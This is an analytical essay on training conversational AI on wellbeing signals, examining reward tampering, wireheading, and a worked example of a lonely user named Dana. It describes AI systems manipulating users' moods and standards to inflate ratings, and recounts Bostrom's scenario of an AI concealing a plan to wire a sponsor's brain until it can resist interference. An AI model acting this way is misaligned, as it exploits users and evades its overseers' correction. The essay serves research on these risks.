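# Inducing contentment instead of improving lives: wellbeing signals as rewards for conversational AI

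## Wellbeing signals and how they could become rewards

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT learn much of their manner from people's ratings of their replies. These ratings capture whether a reply pleased someone at the time. Some researchers want developers to train on something more important, namely how users are doing days or weeks later. A wellbeing signal is any measurement that serves as evidence of this, such as a mood rating, a score on a life-satisfaction questionnaire, or a health record.

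Such a score can rise because a person's life improves, or because the person comes to feel better or judge their life more kindly while their health, work, money and relationships stay the same. An assistant rewarded for raising the score is rewarded in both cases. Writers on AI safety sometimes call the second case wireheading the human, and the worry is that training would favour it.

### From a number to behaviour

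Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a number (the reward) comes back, and the training program adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. For a conversational model the action is a reply. Write x for the user's message, y for the reply and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives that reply to that message. The simplest methods take many small steps of the form

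change in the model's parameters = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r is the reward for this reply, b is the average reward for comparable replies, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. The reply becomes more likely if r is above b and less likely if r is below b. The rule doesn't include how the reply earned its reward, so two replies with the same reward get the same weight in the update, whatever effect they had on the person who read them.

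In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from raters who compare candidate replies and mark the one they prefer. Nobody could rate every reply that a model produces in training, so developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to a stock of comparisons. It gives each reply a score R, and developers fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B comes out as

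P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Reply A wins half the time when the two scores are equal, and about 73% of the time when its score is one point higher. Developers then use the reward model in place of the raters. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because otherwise training tends to produce odd replies that score highly but that no rater would like.

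Training on wellbeing instead of approval would change little in this process. A developer could send users a short questionnaire two weeks after a conversation, fit a reward model to predict the answers, and use its predictions as rewards in training. A model similar to this reward model already exists. *Happiness*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's AI safety textbook, describes a model that learned from human annotators how pleasant or unpleasant a written scenario would be. The model scores touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger at −6. In a scenario where a train is heading towards three people, it scores diverting the train so that it hits one person at −4.6, and doing nothing at −7.9.

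Hendrycks suggests using scores like these as a kind of conscience. The system would keep its own goal but be penalised for any action whose predicted wellbeing score falls below a threshold. It would gain nothing by pushing the score far above that threshold, whereas a system rewarded for wellbeing would keep gaining as the score rose.

### Mood, life satisfaction and daily functioning

Momentary mood is the easiest signal to collect. An app can ask "How good do you feel right now, from 0 to 10?" in the same window as the conversation and get an answer in a second. The answer also varies with last night's sleep, the weather, and what the assistant has just written.

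Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their own life. A standard measure is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), for a total between 5 and 35. One statement is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." To rate it, people have to compare their life with the life they think they should have. Their score can therefore rise because their life has changed or because their ideal has. The scale does not separately record a person's standards, which are the expectations and values behind that ideal.

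Mood and life satisfaction both measure felt contentment, meaning how good a person feels or how favourably they judge their life, whatever state that life is in. Functional outcomes measure what a person does or can do in daily life. A typical question would be "On how many of the past 14 days did you miss work or classes?" This has a correct answer, which an employer's records could confirm, and conversation alone will not easily change it. However, people can misreport their absences, and someone who attends every day can still be miserable.

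These signals can conflict. Someone who has just left a bad marriage may report a low mood, rising life satisfaction and three missed days of work in the same week. A developer who chooses one of the three as the reward is also deciding what counts as success for that user.

### Theories of what the signals should track

Philosophers usually sort accounts of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that pleasure and the absence of suffering are what make a life go well. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, "no matter how we feel emotionally", as Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo put it in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*. Objective-list theorists hold that things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them, and they count pleasure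 as one good among several. Hendrycks illustrates this last view by suggesting that a life devoted to one's community might be better than a life spent counting blades of grass in a field, even for someone who would be happier counting grass.

The signals fit the theories only loosely. A mood rating is a fair but noisy measure of what hedonists care about. A life-satisfaction score only approximates what desire theorists care about, which is whether the world is as the person wants it. The score records whether the person thinks it is, so a man whose business partner is secretly emptying the accounts may still score 30 out of 35. Functional outcomes are closest to the objective lists, although few people would put attendance at work on such a list for its own sake.

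The theories also differ on an assistant that permanently lifts someone's mood and changes nothing else. A hedonist would consider this a real and complete benefit to the person. A desire theorist would say it depends on what the person wanted, and most objective list theorists would say the assistant has provided one of several goods.

### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, reported that rats with electrodes in certain regions of the brain pressed a lever over and over for a brief pulse of current. The lever let the rats skip everything that normally has to happen before they get a reward. According to AISafety.info's *What is “wireheading”?*, some rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst, though the article cites no experiment for this.

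The same article pictures a counter in an agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. Wireheading the agent means turning the counter up directly while its goals in the world stay unmet. In AI safety, the agent is often the AI itself. A system with access to its own reward function might set the reward to its maximum and abandon the task. This could be harmless if the system then did nothing, but dangerous if the system were powerful and took steps to keep people from interfering. AISafety.info lists proponents of shard theory, an account of how training forms a system's motives, among those who doubt this will happen.

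Wireheading can also refer to people. Hendrycks defines it broadly enough to cover drugs as well as electrodes, as bypassing the usual reward circuit to raise happiness directly. Thought experiments about a powerful AI with the goal "make humans happy" tend to end with the AI drugging everyone, or finding some other way to make people feel good that leaves out most of what they live for. A chatbot has only words, which shouldn't be expected to work like an electrical current in the brain, but they can still raise a person's contentment while the rest of their life stays the same.

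When a wellbeing signal is the reward, the AI's reward depends on a person's answer. An AI that acts directly on the person's feelings is therefore also acting on its own reward mechanism, which is a case of what theorists call reward tampering.

### A proposal for a wellbeing mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, call on companies to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. They criticise current training because a rater's preference covers only the next turn. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a good answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation. Labels on single replies don't penalise this.

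Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing as a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, rather than their mood. They give the example of an athlete who is glad of training that hurts. The outcomes they name include less regret, sustained progress towards goals, better self-regulation, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. To measure these, developers would send follow-up surveys to consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. They would use the surveys first for evaluation, and for training only where researchers had validated them. Anderson and colleagues would use the Satisfaction with Life Scale only to evaluate whole studies, alongside measures specific to the decision or behaviour in question.

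Late signals are awkward to train on. If an answer arrives three weeks and forty conversations after the first message, which of the replies deserves the credit? The paper sets out three ways of dealing with this, at rising cost:

- Score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate ambiguity or keeping emotional support apart from endorsement. Researchers would still have to check these markers against real outcomes.
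- Train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out, and use its predictions as a running reward.
- Wait for the outcomes, then compare whole conversations and prefer the ones that ended in lower regret or greater clarity.

Anderson and colleagues state that a denser reward solves only the credit problem, and someone still has to specify the right long-term objective.

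They also want users to choose the assistant's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain why it was pushing back, and the user could overrule it. These choices are their main answer to the charge of paternalism, though they grant that it is incomplete because defaults and labels also steer people. To critics who think long-term measurement is too noisy or intrusive, they reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which shape people's lives without anyone auditing the effect.

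Delaying the survey gives some protection against an assistant that merely induces contentment, because a lift in mood that has gone by the next morning earns no reward two weeks later. But regret and clarity are self-reported, and an assistant can lower regret either by helping someone decide well or by talking them into accepting a bad decision. Waiting longer does not distinguish between the two. The paper lists manipulation among the failures that training should explicitly bound, but does not propose a test for it. Progress towards goals seems a more reliable measure, provided the goals don't change.

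In The Gradient, Lehman and Ngo similarly propose RLHF with feedback about wellbeing, for example from therapists. Because waiting decades for results is impractical, they suggest validated short-term proxies such as the quality of a person's intimate relationships. They also write that "we do not want measures to be direct optimization targets", because a system that optimised a measure that left out autonomy might make people happy by taking their decisions away. These two positions seem to conflict, since a proxy that supplies the reward in RLHF is a direct optimisation target. Their remedy is to use many different measures and revise them as they fail, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

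### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it judges success by whether people leave having done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. That inference is shaky because people also return to what soothes them. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that an update earlier that year made the model too agreeable. It withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback and began improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI does not say in the post whether those measures are used in training.

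OpenAI's public *Model Spec* sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version barred the model from pursuing goals, such as revenue for OpenAI, beyond those its instructions entail. A year later OpenAI reorganised the document, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, two of which bear on wellbeing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises "human agency" as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and says "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

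*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to time for reflection, and may raise such points, but should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual view as a decision the user has made. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

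Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude and plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic warns in it about technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. The company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to for "real positive value" and not out of compulsion. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life.

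Both companies also test how their models treat vulnerable users. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. Anthropic evaluates how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and how often it tells users what they want to hear. These tests assess what the models write, but they don't measure whether users are better off a month later.

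There is little public evidence on whether any developer already trains on a wellbeing signal. Anderson and colleagues write that existing alignment agendas do not make long-term wellbeing a target of post-training, the stage at which RLHF takes place. Their claim concerns research agendas, and companies seldom publish the exact rewards they use. OpenAI's work on measuring long-term usefulness could in principle supply such a reward, and Anderson and colleagues recommend moving a measure from evaluation into training once researchers have validated it.

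## The argument, premise by premise

A developer who moved such a measure from evaluation into training would have to answer an argument with four premises.

1. The signal depends on the user's feelings and standards as well as on their life circumstances. Psychologists can test this by checking whether people's ratings move while their health, work and relationships stay the same.
2. An assistant can change feelings and standards while circumstances stay as they are. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to different assistants by chance and compare them afterwards.
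3. Training favours whatever raises the signal most cheaply. "Cheaply" here means with the fewest conversations. The theory of reinforcement learning bears on this, and so do experiments in which researchers reward a model for how people feel and watch how its replies change.
4. A rise that comes only from changed feelings or standards is not, or not fully, an improvement in the person's life. This is a claim about what wellbeing is, so the evidence consists of philosophical arguments. Hedonists reject it where the person really does feel better.

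The conclusion is that training on a wellbeing signal will produce an assistant that makes people content instead of improving their lives. This doesn't follow from the four premises alone. Suppose an assistant could cheer people up only slightly but could easily find them friends and jobs. All four premises would be true, and training would still favour finding friends and jobs. The argument also needs the premise that changing how people feel raises the signal by more than changing their lives does.

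### Machines told to make people happy

Early versions of the argument took this comparison for granted because they concerned machines with almost unlimited power. They attacked a proposal by Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) argued that laws for robots are too ambiguous to control a machine much cleverer than its makers, and that developers should give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and developers would use this learned recognition to reward more capable machines. The more capable machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as rewards.

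Hibbard did see a danger in rewarding a machine for average happiness, because it could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machine to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children, but he did not discuss what it might do to the people it kept alive.

In *Re*, a message to a mailing list, Hibbard (2003) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that a drug, "euphoride", would satisfy the reward. Hibbard replies that only an unintelligent machine would pursue immediate reactions. An intelligent one would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness goes with loneliness and drug addiction. He adds that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her.

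This is a good answer to worries about a short-sighted machine. But an accurate model of the world would include both that friends make people happy and that a sufficiently good drug does. The model only predicts what each would do, and the reward determines which one the machine picks. Hibbard presumably refrains from drugging his wife because he cares about her as well as about the sound of her voice.

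In his better-known version, from a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, since it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

One of Yudkowsky's two replies in *Magical Categories* is about learning from examples. If programmers label some photographs of smiles as positive, and frowns, cats and boats as negative, many concepts fit the labels, including some that cover molecular smiley faces. The machine can distinguish these from human smiles and still classify both as smiles.

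Yudkowsky's other reply grants Hibbard a machine with exactly the right concept of a human smile. While the machine is weak, it can only produce smiles by pleasing people, so it behaves well. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles. This reply matters more here because the machine understands what a smile is and still finds an easier way to produce one. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky added that the early period would look like experimental confirmation that the method works.

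The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells a similar story about happiness itself in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". At first it answers questions helpfully, shows a delightful personality and makes money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. If it isn't yet strong enough to resist interference, it may hide the plan until it is.

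Adding exceptions to the goal doesn't help much. A commentary on Bostrom from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The AI paralyses their facial muscles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

Hibbard eventually gave up his proposal, but not because of the smiley-face objection. By 2008 he had replaced happy expressions with "long-term life satisfaction" as what a machine should value. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, concedes that such a machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. This is the closest early statement of the present argument. It covers standards as well as moods, since someone who expects less is easier to satisfy, and it applies even when the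 signal already measures long-term satisfaction.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, gave a mathematical version for an ideal agent whose rewards come from a human supervisor. They proved that any course of events with the maximum reward at every step is optimal for this agent, whatever the agent does to the supervisor. Their examples include giving the supervisor a drug that makes them happy and likely to approve of anything, or false memories of good things the AI has done. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions about practical neural networks from results for ideal agents. The theorem identifies the behaviour that would score highest, but a real training run may never find it.

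Helping the sponsor could hardly earn a machine as much reward as supplying pleasure directly through electrodes, so that case needs no careful comparison of the effort involved. A chatbot's comfort may be weak or brief, so whether comforting earns more than helping depends on how strong and lasting each effect is and how much effort each takes.

### Ten conversations with Dana

Dana, an invented user, has moved to a new city and is lonely. She has ten conversations with an assistant and then rates her life from 0 to 10. Before the first conversation, she would have rated it 4.

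In each conversation, the assistant can either comfort her or give practical help, such as finding a walking group near her flat and working out with her what to say when she gets there. Comfort adds 0.3 to her rating and changes nothing else. Practical help has a 40% chance of changing her circumstances, which adds 0.5 to her rating if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. Practical help therefore adds an average of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

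Ten comforting conversations add 3.0 points and ten helpful ones add 2.0 on average, so Dana ends at 7 if the assistant comforts her and at about 6 if it helps. She would end higher with help only if it worked in at least seven of the ten conversations, which would happen about one time in twenty.

Suppose a developer trains the assistant on many users like her, and it starts out comforting half of them and helping the other half. The average gain is 2.5. Training makes comfort more common because its gain is 0.5 above that average, and makes help rarer because its gain is 0.5 below. The assistant therefore learns to help less often, even though help was improving users' lives and raising their ratings.

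The result changes if the developer waits. Suppose Dana answers the survey some weeks later, when only a third of the comfort effect survives, while the friends from the walking group are still there. Ten comforting conversations now give +1.0 and ten helpful ones still give +2.0, so training favours help. In general, if s is the share of the comfort effect that survives until the survey and p is the chance that help works, comfort wins when

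0.3 × s > 0.5 × p

If the survey is immediate, all of the comfort remains (s = 1), and help has to work more than 60% of the time to earn a higher reward than comfort. If only a third of the comfort lasts until the survey, help has to work more than 20% of the time. At the original 40% success rate for help, comfort earns the higher reward only if more than two thirds of its effect lasts.

A late survey loses much of this advantage if the assistant can talk to Dana again just before it. One more comforting conversation would raise the comfort total from 1.0 to 1.3, which is still lower than the total for help. Four in the last few days would raise it to 2.2, which is higher. Four more helpful conversations would add almost nothing before the survey, because Dana won't have made friends by Wednesday in a group she hears about on Monday.

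The assistant gets the most reward by combining help and comfort. Ten helpful conversations followed by four comforting ones give 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2. An assistant trained on this survey would learn to help first and comfort towards the end, with more than a third of its reward coming from the comfort. Dana would be much better off than with comfort alone, but her score would overstate how much her life had improved.

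The developer could survey people on random dates, so that the assistant can't time its comfort to the survey. This should work for someone who opens the app once a month, but it would do little for someone who talks to the assistant every day, because they would have had a comforting conversation recently whenever the survey arrived.

The example also separates comfort from help more neatly than real life does. Comfort might give Dana the courage to go to the walking group, which would change her circumstances too. She might equally stay at home and talk to the assistant, and the comfort would then have deprived her of something the early survey didn't measure.

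### How realistic the numbers are

There is some evidence that the appeal of a warm assistant fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking, which changed how much it joked, expressed feelings and showed interest in the user. In one trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and the month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

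The gap shrank by 62%, close to the two thirds that Dana loses, but the two figures measure different things. The trial measured how engaging people found an assistant they were still using, while Dana's figure concerns how much of a lift in life satisfaction outlasts the conversations. The health result is more relevant because it suggests that ordinary warmth may have little effect on a later wellbeing score, which counts against the second premise. But nobody had trained these models to raise such a score, and a model trained to do so might find something more effective than warmth.

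Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment grew while the appeal declined. Relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. This makes it more plausible that an assistant could raise survey scores by comforting people just beforehand, since people who keep coming back give it many chances to do so.

The 40% chance that help works may be too high. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which users readily took personal advice from assistants but their wellbeing did not improve. If help worked for Dana only one time in ten, ten helpful conversations would add only 0.5, and comfort would score higher than help even at the late survey, after losing two thirds of its effect. A developer could therefore reduce the problem without changing the reward, by making the assistant better at helping.

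Changes in standards are harder to deal with than changes in mood, because they may last. Suppose the assistant persuades Dana that most adults have hardly any close friends and that she was expecting too much. If each conversation adds 0.25 and the effect doesn't fade, she is 2.5 points up at the late survey, which is more than she gains from help, even without a top-up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) calls the general pattern "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term reward at the expense of long-term wellbeing. The paper also treats nudging people towards preferences that are easier to fulfil as reward hacking, an idea it takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

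Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated people who repeatedly take recommendations from a truthful, non-coercive AI. When the AI could affect their values, it changed their goals drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. This makes it plausible that small nudges add up, but it doesn't show how much an assistant would influence Dana, whose friends and family would have their own views on how many friends she needs.

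### Whether training finds the cheaper route

Developers who intend to use a late survey may still end up training mostly on early signals. Anderson and colleagues point out that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, so training drifts towards signals that are frequent and available. For Dana this could mean a mood rating after each conversation, which immediately reflects the comfort but barely reflects the effect of the walking group.

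In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at the Chinese company Tencent. They used a second language model to play users, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and the final score, divided by 100, was the reward. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 such situations, with conversations of up to ten turns. Its average score on their test rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best run.

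The replies changed as the third premise predicts. On a scale from −5 (oriented towards solutions) to +5 (oriented towards empathy), the model started at about −4.5, and every training run moved it sharply towards empathy. The two versions that reasoned before replying reached about +4. Praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare in every run.

In the best run, though, the advice the model did give went from lowering the emotion score to raising it, and one of the versions without a reasoning step improved most at crafting solutions. Wang and colleagues regard the overall shift as a successful move from shallow solutions to real empathy, and they may well be right when the user is someone whose father has just died.

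The experiment is weaker evidence about late surveys. The prompt told the model that its goal was to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, so the reward may not explain the whole shift. The simulated users also had no life outside the conversation, and advice could earn reward only through how they felt when they heard it. In Dana's case, this is like asking for her rating before she has left the flat.

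## Reward tampering when the measuring instrument is a person

An assistant can raise Dana's rating by changing her circumstances, her mood or what she expects of her life, and the developer sees the same number go up in each case. The theory of reward tampering, which deals with agents that can influence whatever produces their reward, offers a way to distinguish these cases.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two rewards:

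observed reward = R(S; Θ)

intended reward = R(S; Θ*)

The function R turns S, the state of the world, into a number. Θ stands for the settings of the reward function in use, and Θ* for the settings that would reward the task the designer intended. Because training uses only the observed reward, an agent can raise its reward by changing the world, which is usually what the designer wants, or by changing Θ.

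Everitt and colleagues use a small grid game as their running example of what they call tampering with the reward function. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the reward function's settings. The agent can also tamper with the reward function by stepping on squares that flip those settings directly. It earns the most by making rocks and diamonds both worth +1 and collecting everything.

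In another version of the game, the agent tampers with the reward function's input rather than the function itself. It sticks pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens and goes to the goal area, where the reward function counts the pictures as diamonds. Virtual reality is one of the paper's human examples, since people put on headsets partly to fool their brains into responding as if they were somewhere more interesting.

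### Three routes to a higher rating

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decisions, the things they affect and the reward, with an arrow wherever one thing can directly affect another. Researchers use it to find instrumental goals, which are things an agent would bring about as a means to reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if the arrows lead from a decision, through that thing, to the reward.

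For Dana's life-satisfaction rating, the diagram has three main paths:

- assistant's replies → circumstances → rating → reward
- assistant's replies → mood → rating → reward
- assistant's replies → standards → rating → reward

Suppose, for simplicity, that she arrives at her rating like this:

rating = 5 + circumstances − standards + mood

She starts with circumstances of 2, standards of 3 and a mood of 0, which gives her rating of 4. A new friend could raise her circumstances to 3, a kind conversation could raise her mood to 1, or a persuasive one could lower her standards to 2. Any one of these changes would raise her rating to 5.

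The real diagram would also have arrows from mood and standards to circumstances. Someone in a good mood is more likely to turn up at the walking group, and someone who has stopped expecting friends may stop looking for them. These arrows complicate most of the remedies.

### Which kind of tampering this is

If we treat Dana as the reward function, with her life as the input and a rating as the output, her standards are its settings. Lowering them looks like stepping on the squares in the grid game. Lifting her mood is more like sticking a picture on the lens, because it makes her life look better to her without changing her life or her standards. But if the survey question is how good she feels right now, the developer set out to measure mood, so raising it is not tampering, just as pushing a diamond into the goal area is not.

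The fit is looser than this suggests. In the developer's system, the reward function is code that reads Dana's answer, and nothing the assistant says to her changes that code. On that view, lowering her standards is input tampering as well, since it changes the number she gives for the same life. Everitt and colleagues accept that the classification depends on which part of the world one interprets as the reward function. A reward function in code can be queried any number of times, as they also point out, but nobody can get Dana to rate ten thousand hypothetical lives.

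Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, reject both labels for systems that recommend articles and earn reward from clicks. They argue that the user is part of such a system's environment, and that influencing the user is "transition tampering" because it changes how the environment responds to the system's actions. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, would say that social media algorithms that stir up users' emotions to collect "likes", if they exist, are tampering with their reward process, provided their intended task is to serve useful content.

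This distinction affects which remedies will work. Several of them assume that the reward function's settings don't influence anything else in the world. That is reasonable when the settings are lines of code, but not when they are a person's standards, which affect what she does all day.

### A path is not yet an incentive to manipulate

An assistant can influence a person's wellbeing rating by improving their circumstances, which is what the developer wants it to do. The assistant would learn nothing from a rating it couldn't affect. It is therefore wrong to summarise this theory, as people sometimes do, as the claim that any signal an AI can influence will reward manipulation.

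A path also shows only that an instrumental goal is possible. An arrow from mood to the signal means that the signal can depend on mood, but the actual dependence may be zero. If the signal were an attendance record, and Dana went to work whatever her mood, the assistant would gain nothing by cheering her up. Everitt and colleagues therefore write that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but never prove that there is one.

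To find out whether a particular system has an incentive, one needs numbers as well as arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X by the condition

E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward under an optimal policy, and E means the expected value. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the rest of the agent's influence is unchanged. If replacing X's value this way changes the expected reward for every optimal policy, the agent has an incentive to control X. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision through X to the reward.

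If the assistant must either comfort Dana in all ten conversations or help her in all ten, comfort is the better choice under an immediate survey, and her final rating is 7. If we then replace her mood with the one she would have had after ten helpful conversations, her rating falls back to 4, so the assistant has an incentive to control her mood.

With the late survey and no last-minute comforting, helping her is the better choice, and she ends at 6 on average. If we replaced only her mood with the one left over from ten comforting conversations, she would be at 7. By this definition, the assistant therefore still has an incentive to control her mood. Doing so would be worthwhile if it took no conversations, but here it would use up the ones needed to help her find friends.

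*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that results based only on diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives. Whether training on wellbeing signals would favour comfort over help depends on that comparison, so the theory can't settle the question. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also separates incentives from intentions. An intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, whereas an incentive of this kind concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable.

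Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a more direct criterion. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it acts differently than it would have after the same training in a world where its actions couldn't affect users' preferences. A developer could apply this to Dana's assistant by training a second copy on simulated users whose moods and standards never respond to what it writes. If the first copy comforts people much more than the second, the difference comes from the reward it can get by changing users' moods and standards. The reliability of this comparison would depend on how closely the simulated users otherwise resembled real ones.

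### Who says which route is illegitimate

Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function (RF) in terms of "intended-RF conditions", under which the user hopes that the reward function in use will come to match the intended one. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail. In the grid game, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user to avoid correction and doesn't step on the settings squares. Formally, the conditions are a set of permitted combinations of states and actions, and the definition doesn't specify which combinations belong in the set. The definition of input tampering has a similar gap, since it refers to an "intended range of variation". For example, an agent may change what its camera sees by turning its head, but not by taping pictures to the lens.

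Someone would have to write such conditions for Dana. Suppose the assistant tells her that most people her age have fewer close friends than she thinks. If she got her idea of a normal social life from other people's holiday photographs, a good friend might tell her the same thing, and she would be right to adjust. If the assistant says it to stop her minding that she is alone, most of us would call that manipulation. Both conversations follow the same arrow and might contain the same sentence.

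The theory takes the conditions as given, so it cannot justify objecting to one conversation and not the other. Everitt and colleagues set out to protect an intended task and leave open how to specify it, so this limit isn't a failure given that aim. But calling the assistant's influence on standards "reward tampering" adds nothing to the case against it, which has to rest on an account of what is good for Dana.

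Health researchers have run into the same problem. They use the term response shift for a change in questionnaire scores that a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10. The patient then has renal colic, learns what really bad pain is like, and rates the same back pain at 3.

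The model has one arrow from psychological adaptation to the questionnaire answers and another to quality of life itself. Only the first produces response shift. With back pain, it's fairly clear which arrow applies. But someone who comes to care more about relationships than physical fitness after a car crash may have changed how they answer, or may really have a better life than before. To decide which, researchers need to define quality of life.

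This research also suggests how an assistant might change users' standards. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative health studies, found that researchers inferred response shift in all 14, although they had set out to examine it. Some of the evidence involved patients comparing themselves with people in poorer health, which an assistant could prompt users to do in one sentence.

People's standards for rating their own wellbeing can also shift in ways that lower the score. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial comparing antidepressants with psychotherapy in 155 patients. After treatment, the patients' standards had shifted so that their questionnaires overstated their remaining symptoms and understated their improvement. The shift was larger in those who had received psychotherapy. If that pattern carried over to chatbots, a reward based on such questionnaires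 would penalise an assistant for teaching people to recognise their symptoms.

### Judging her life by the standards she started with

The proposed remedies all try to remove the path through the sensitive variable. The theory is most useful here because a result showing that no path exists holds however capable the agent becomes.

One remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, has the agent evaluate future states with the reward function it has now. For Dana, the developer would judge her later life by her standards at the first conversation:

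reward = 5 + later circumstances − standards at the start + later mood

For recommender systems, *Agent Incentives* proposes training a separate model of the user's preferences and rewarding the system for the clicks this model predicts. Dana's developer could similarly ask her at the start how she would rate various lives, fit a model to her answers, and later give the model the facts about her friends and her job. Persuading her to expect less would then not increase the system's reward.

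This works only if the reward function is "private", meaning that it doesn't directly affect the state of the world. Dana's standards aren't private in this sense. If ambitious people go out more, an assistant rewarded by her original standards still has a reason to influence her present ones, because they affect whether she meets anyone. That influence might be harmless encouragement or relentless nagging.

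The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on the person's later standards. But someone who wants to become less envious cares about her later standards, and a reward fixed at the start would give the assistant no credit for helping her.

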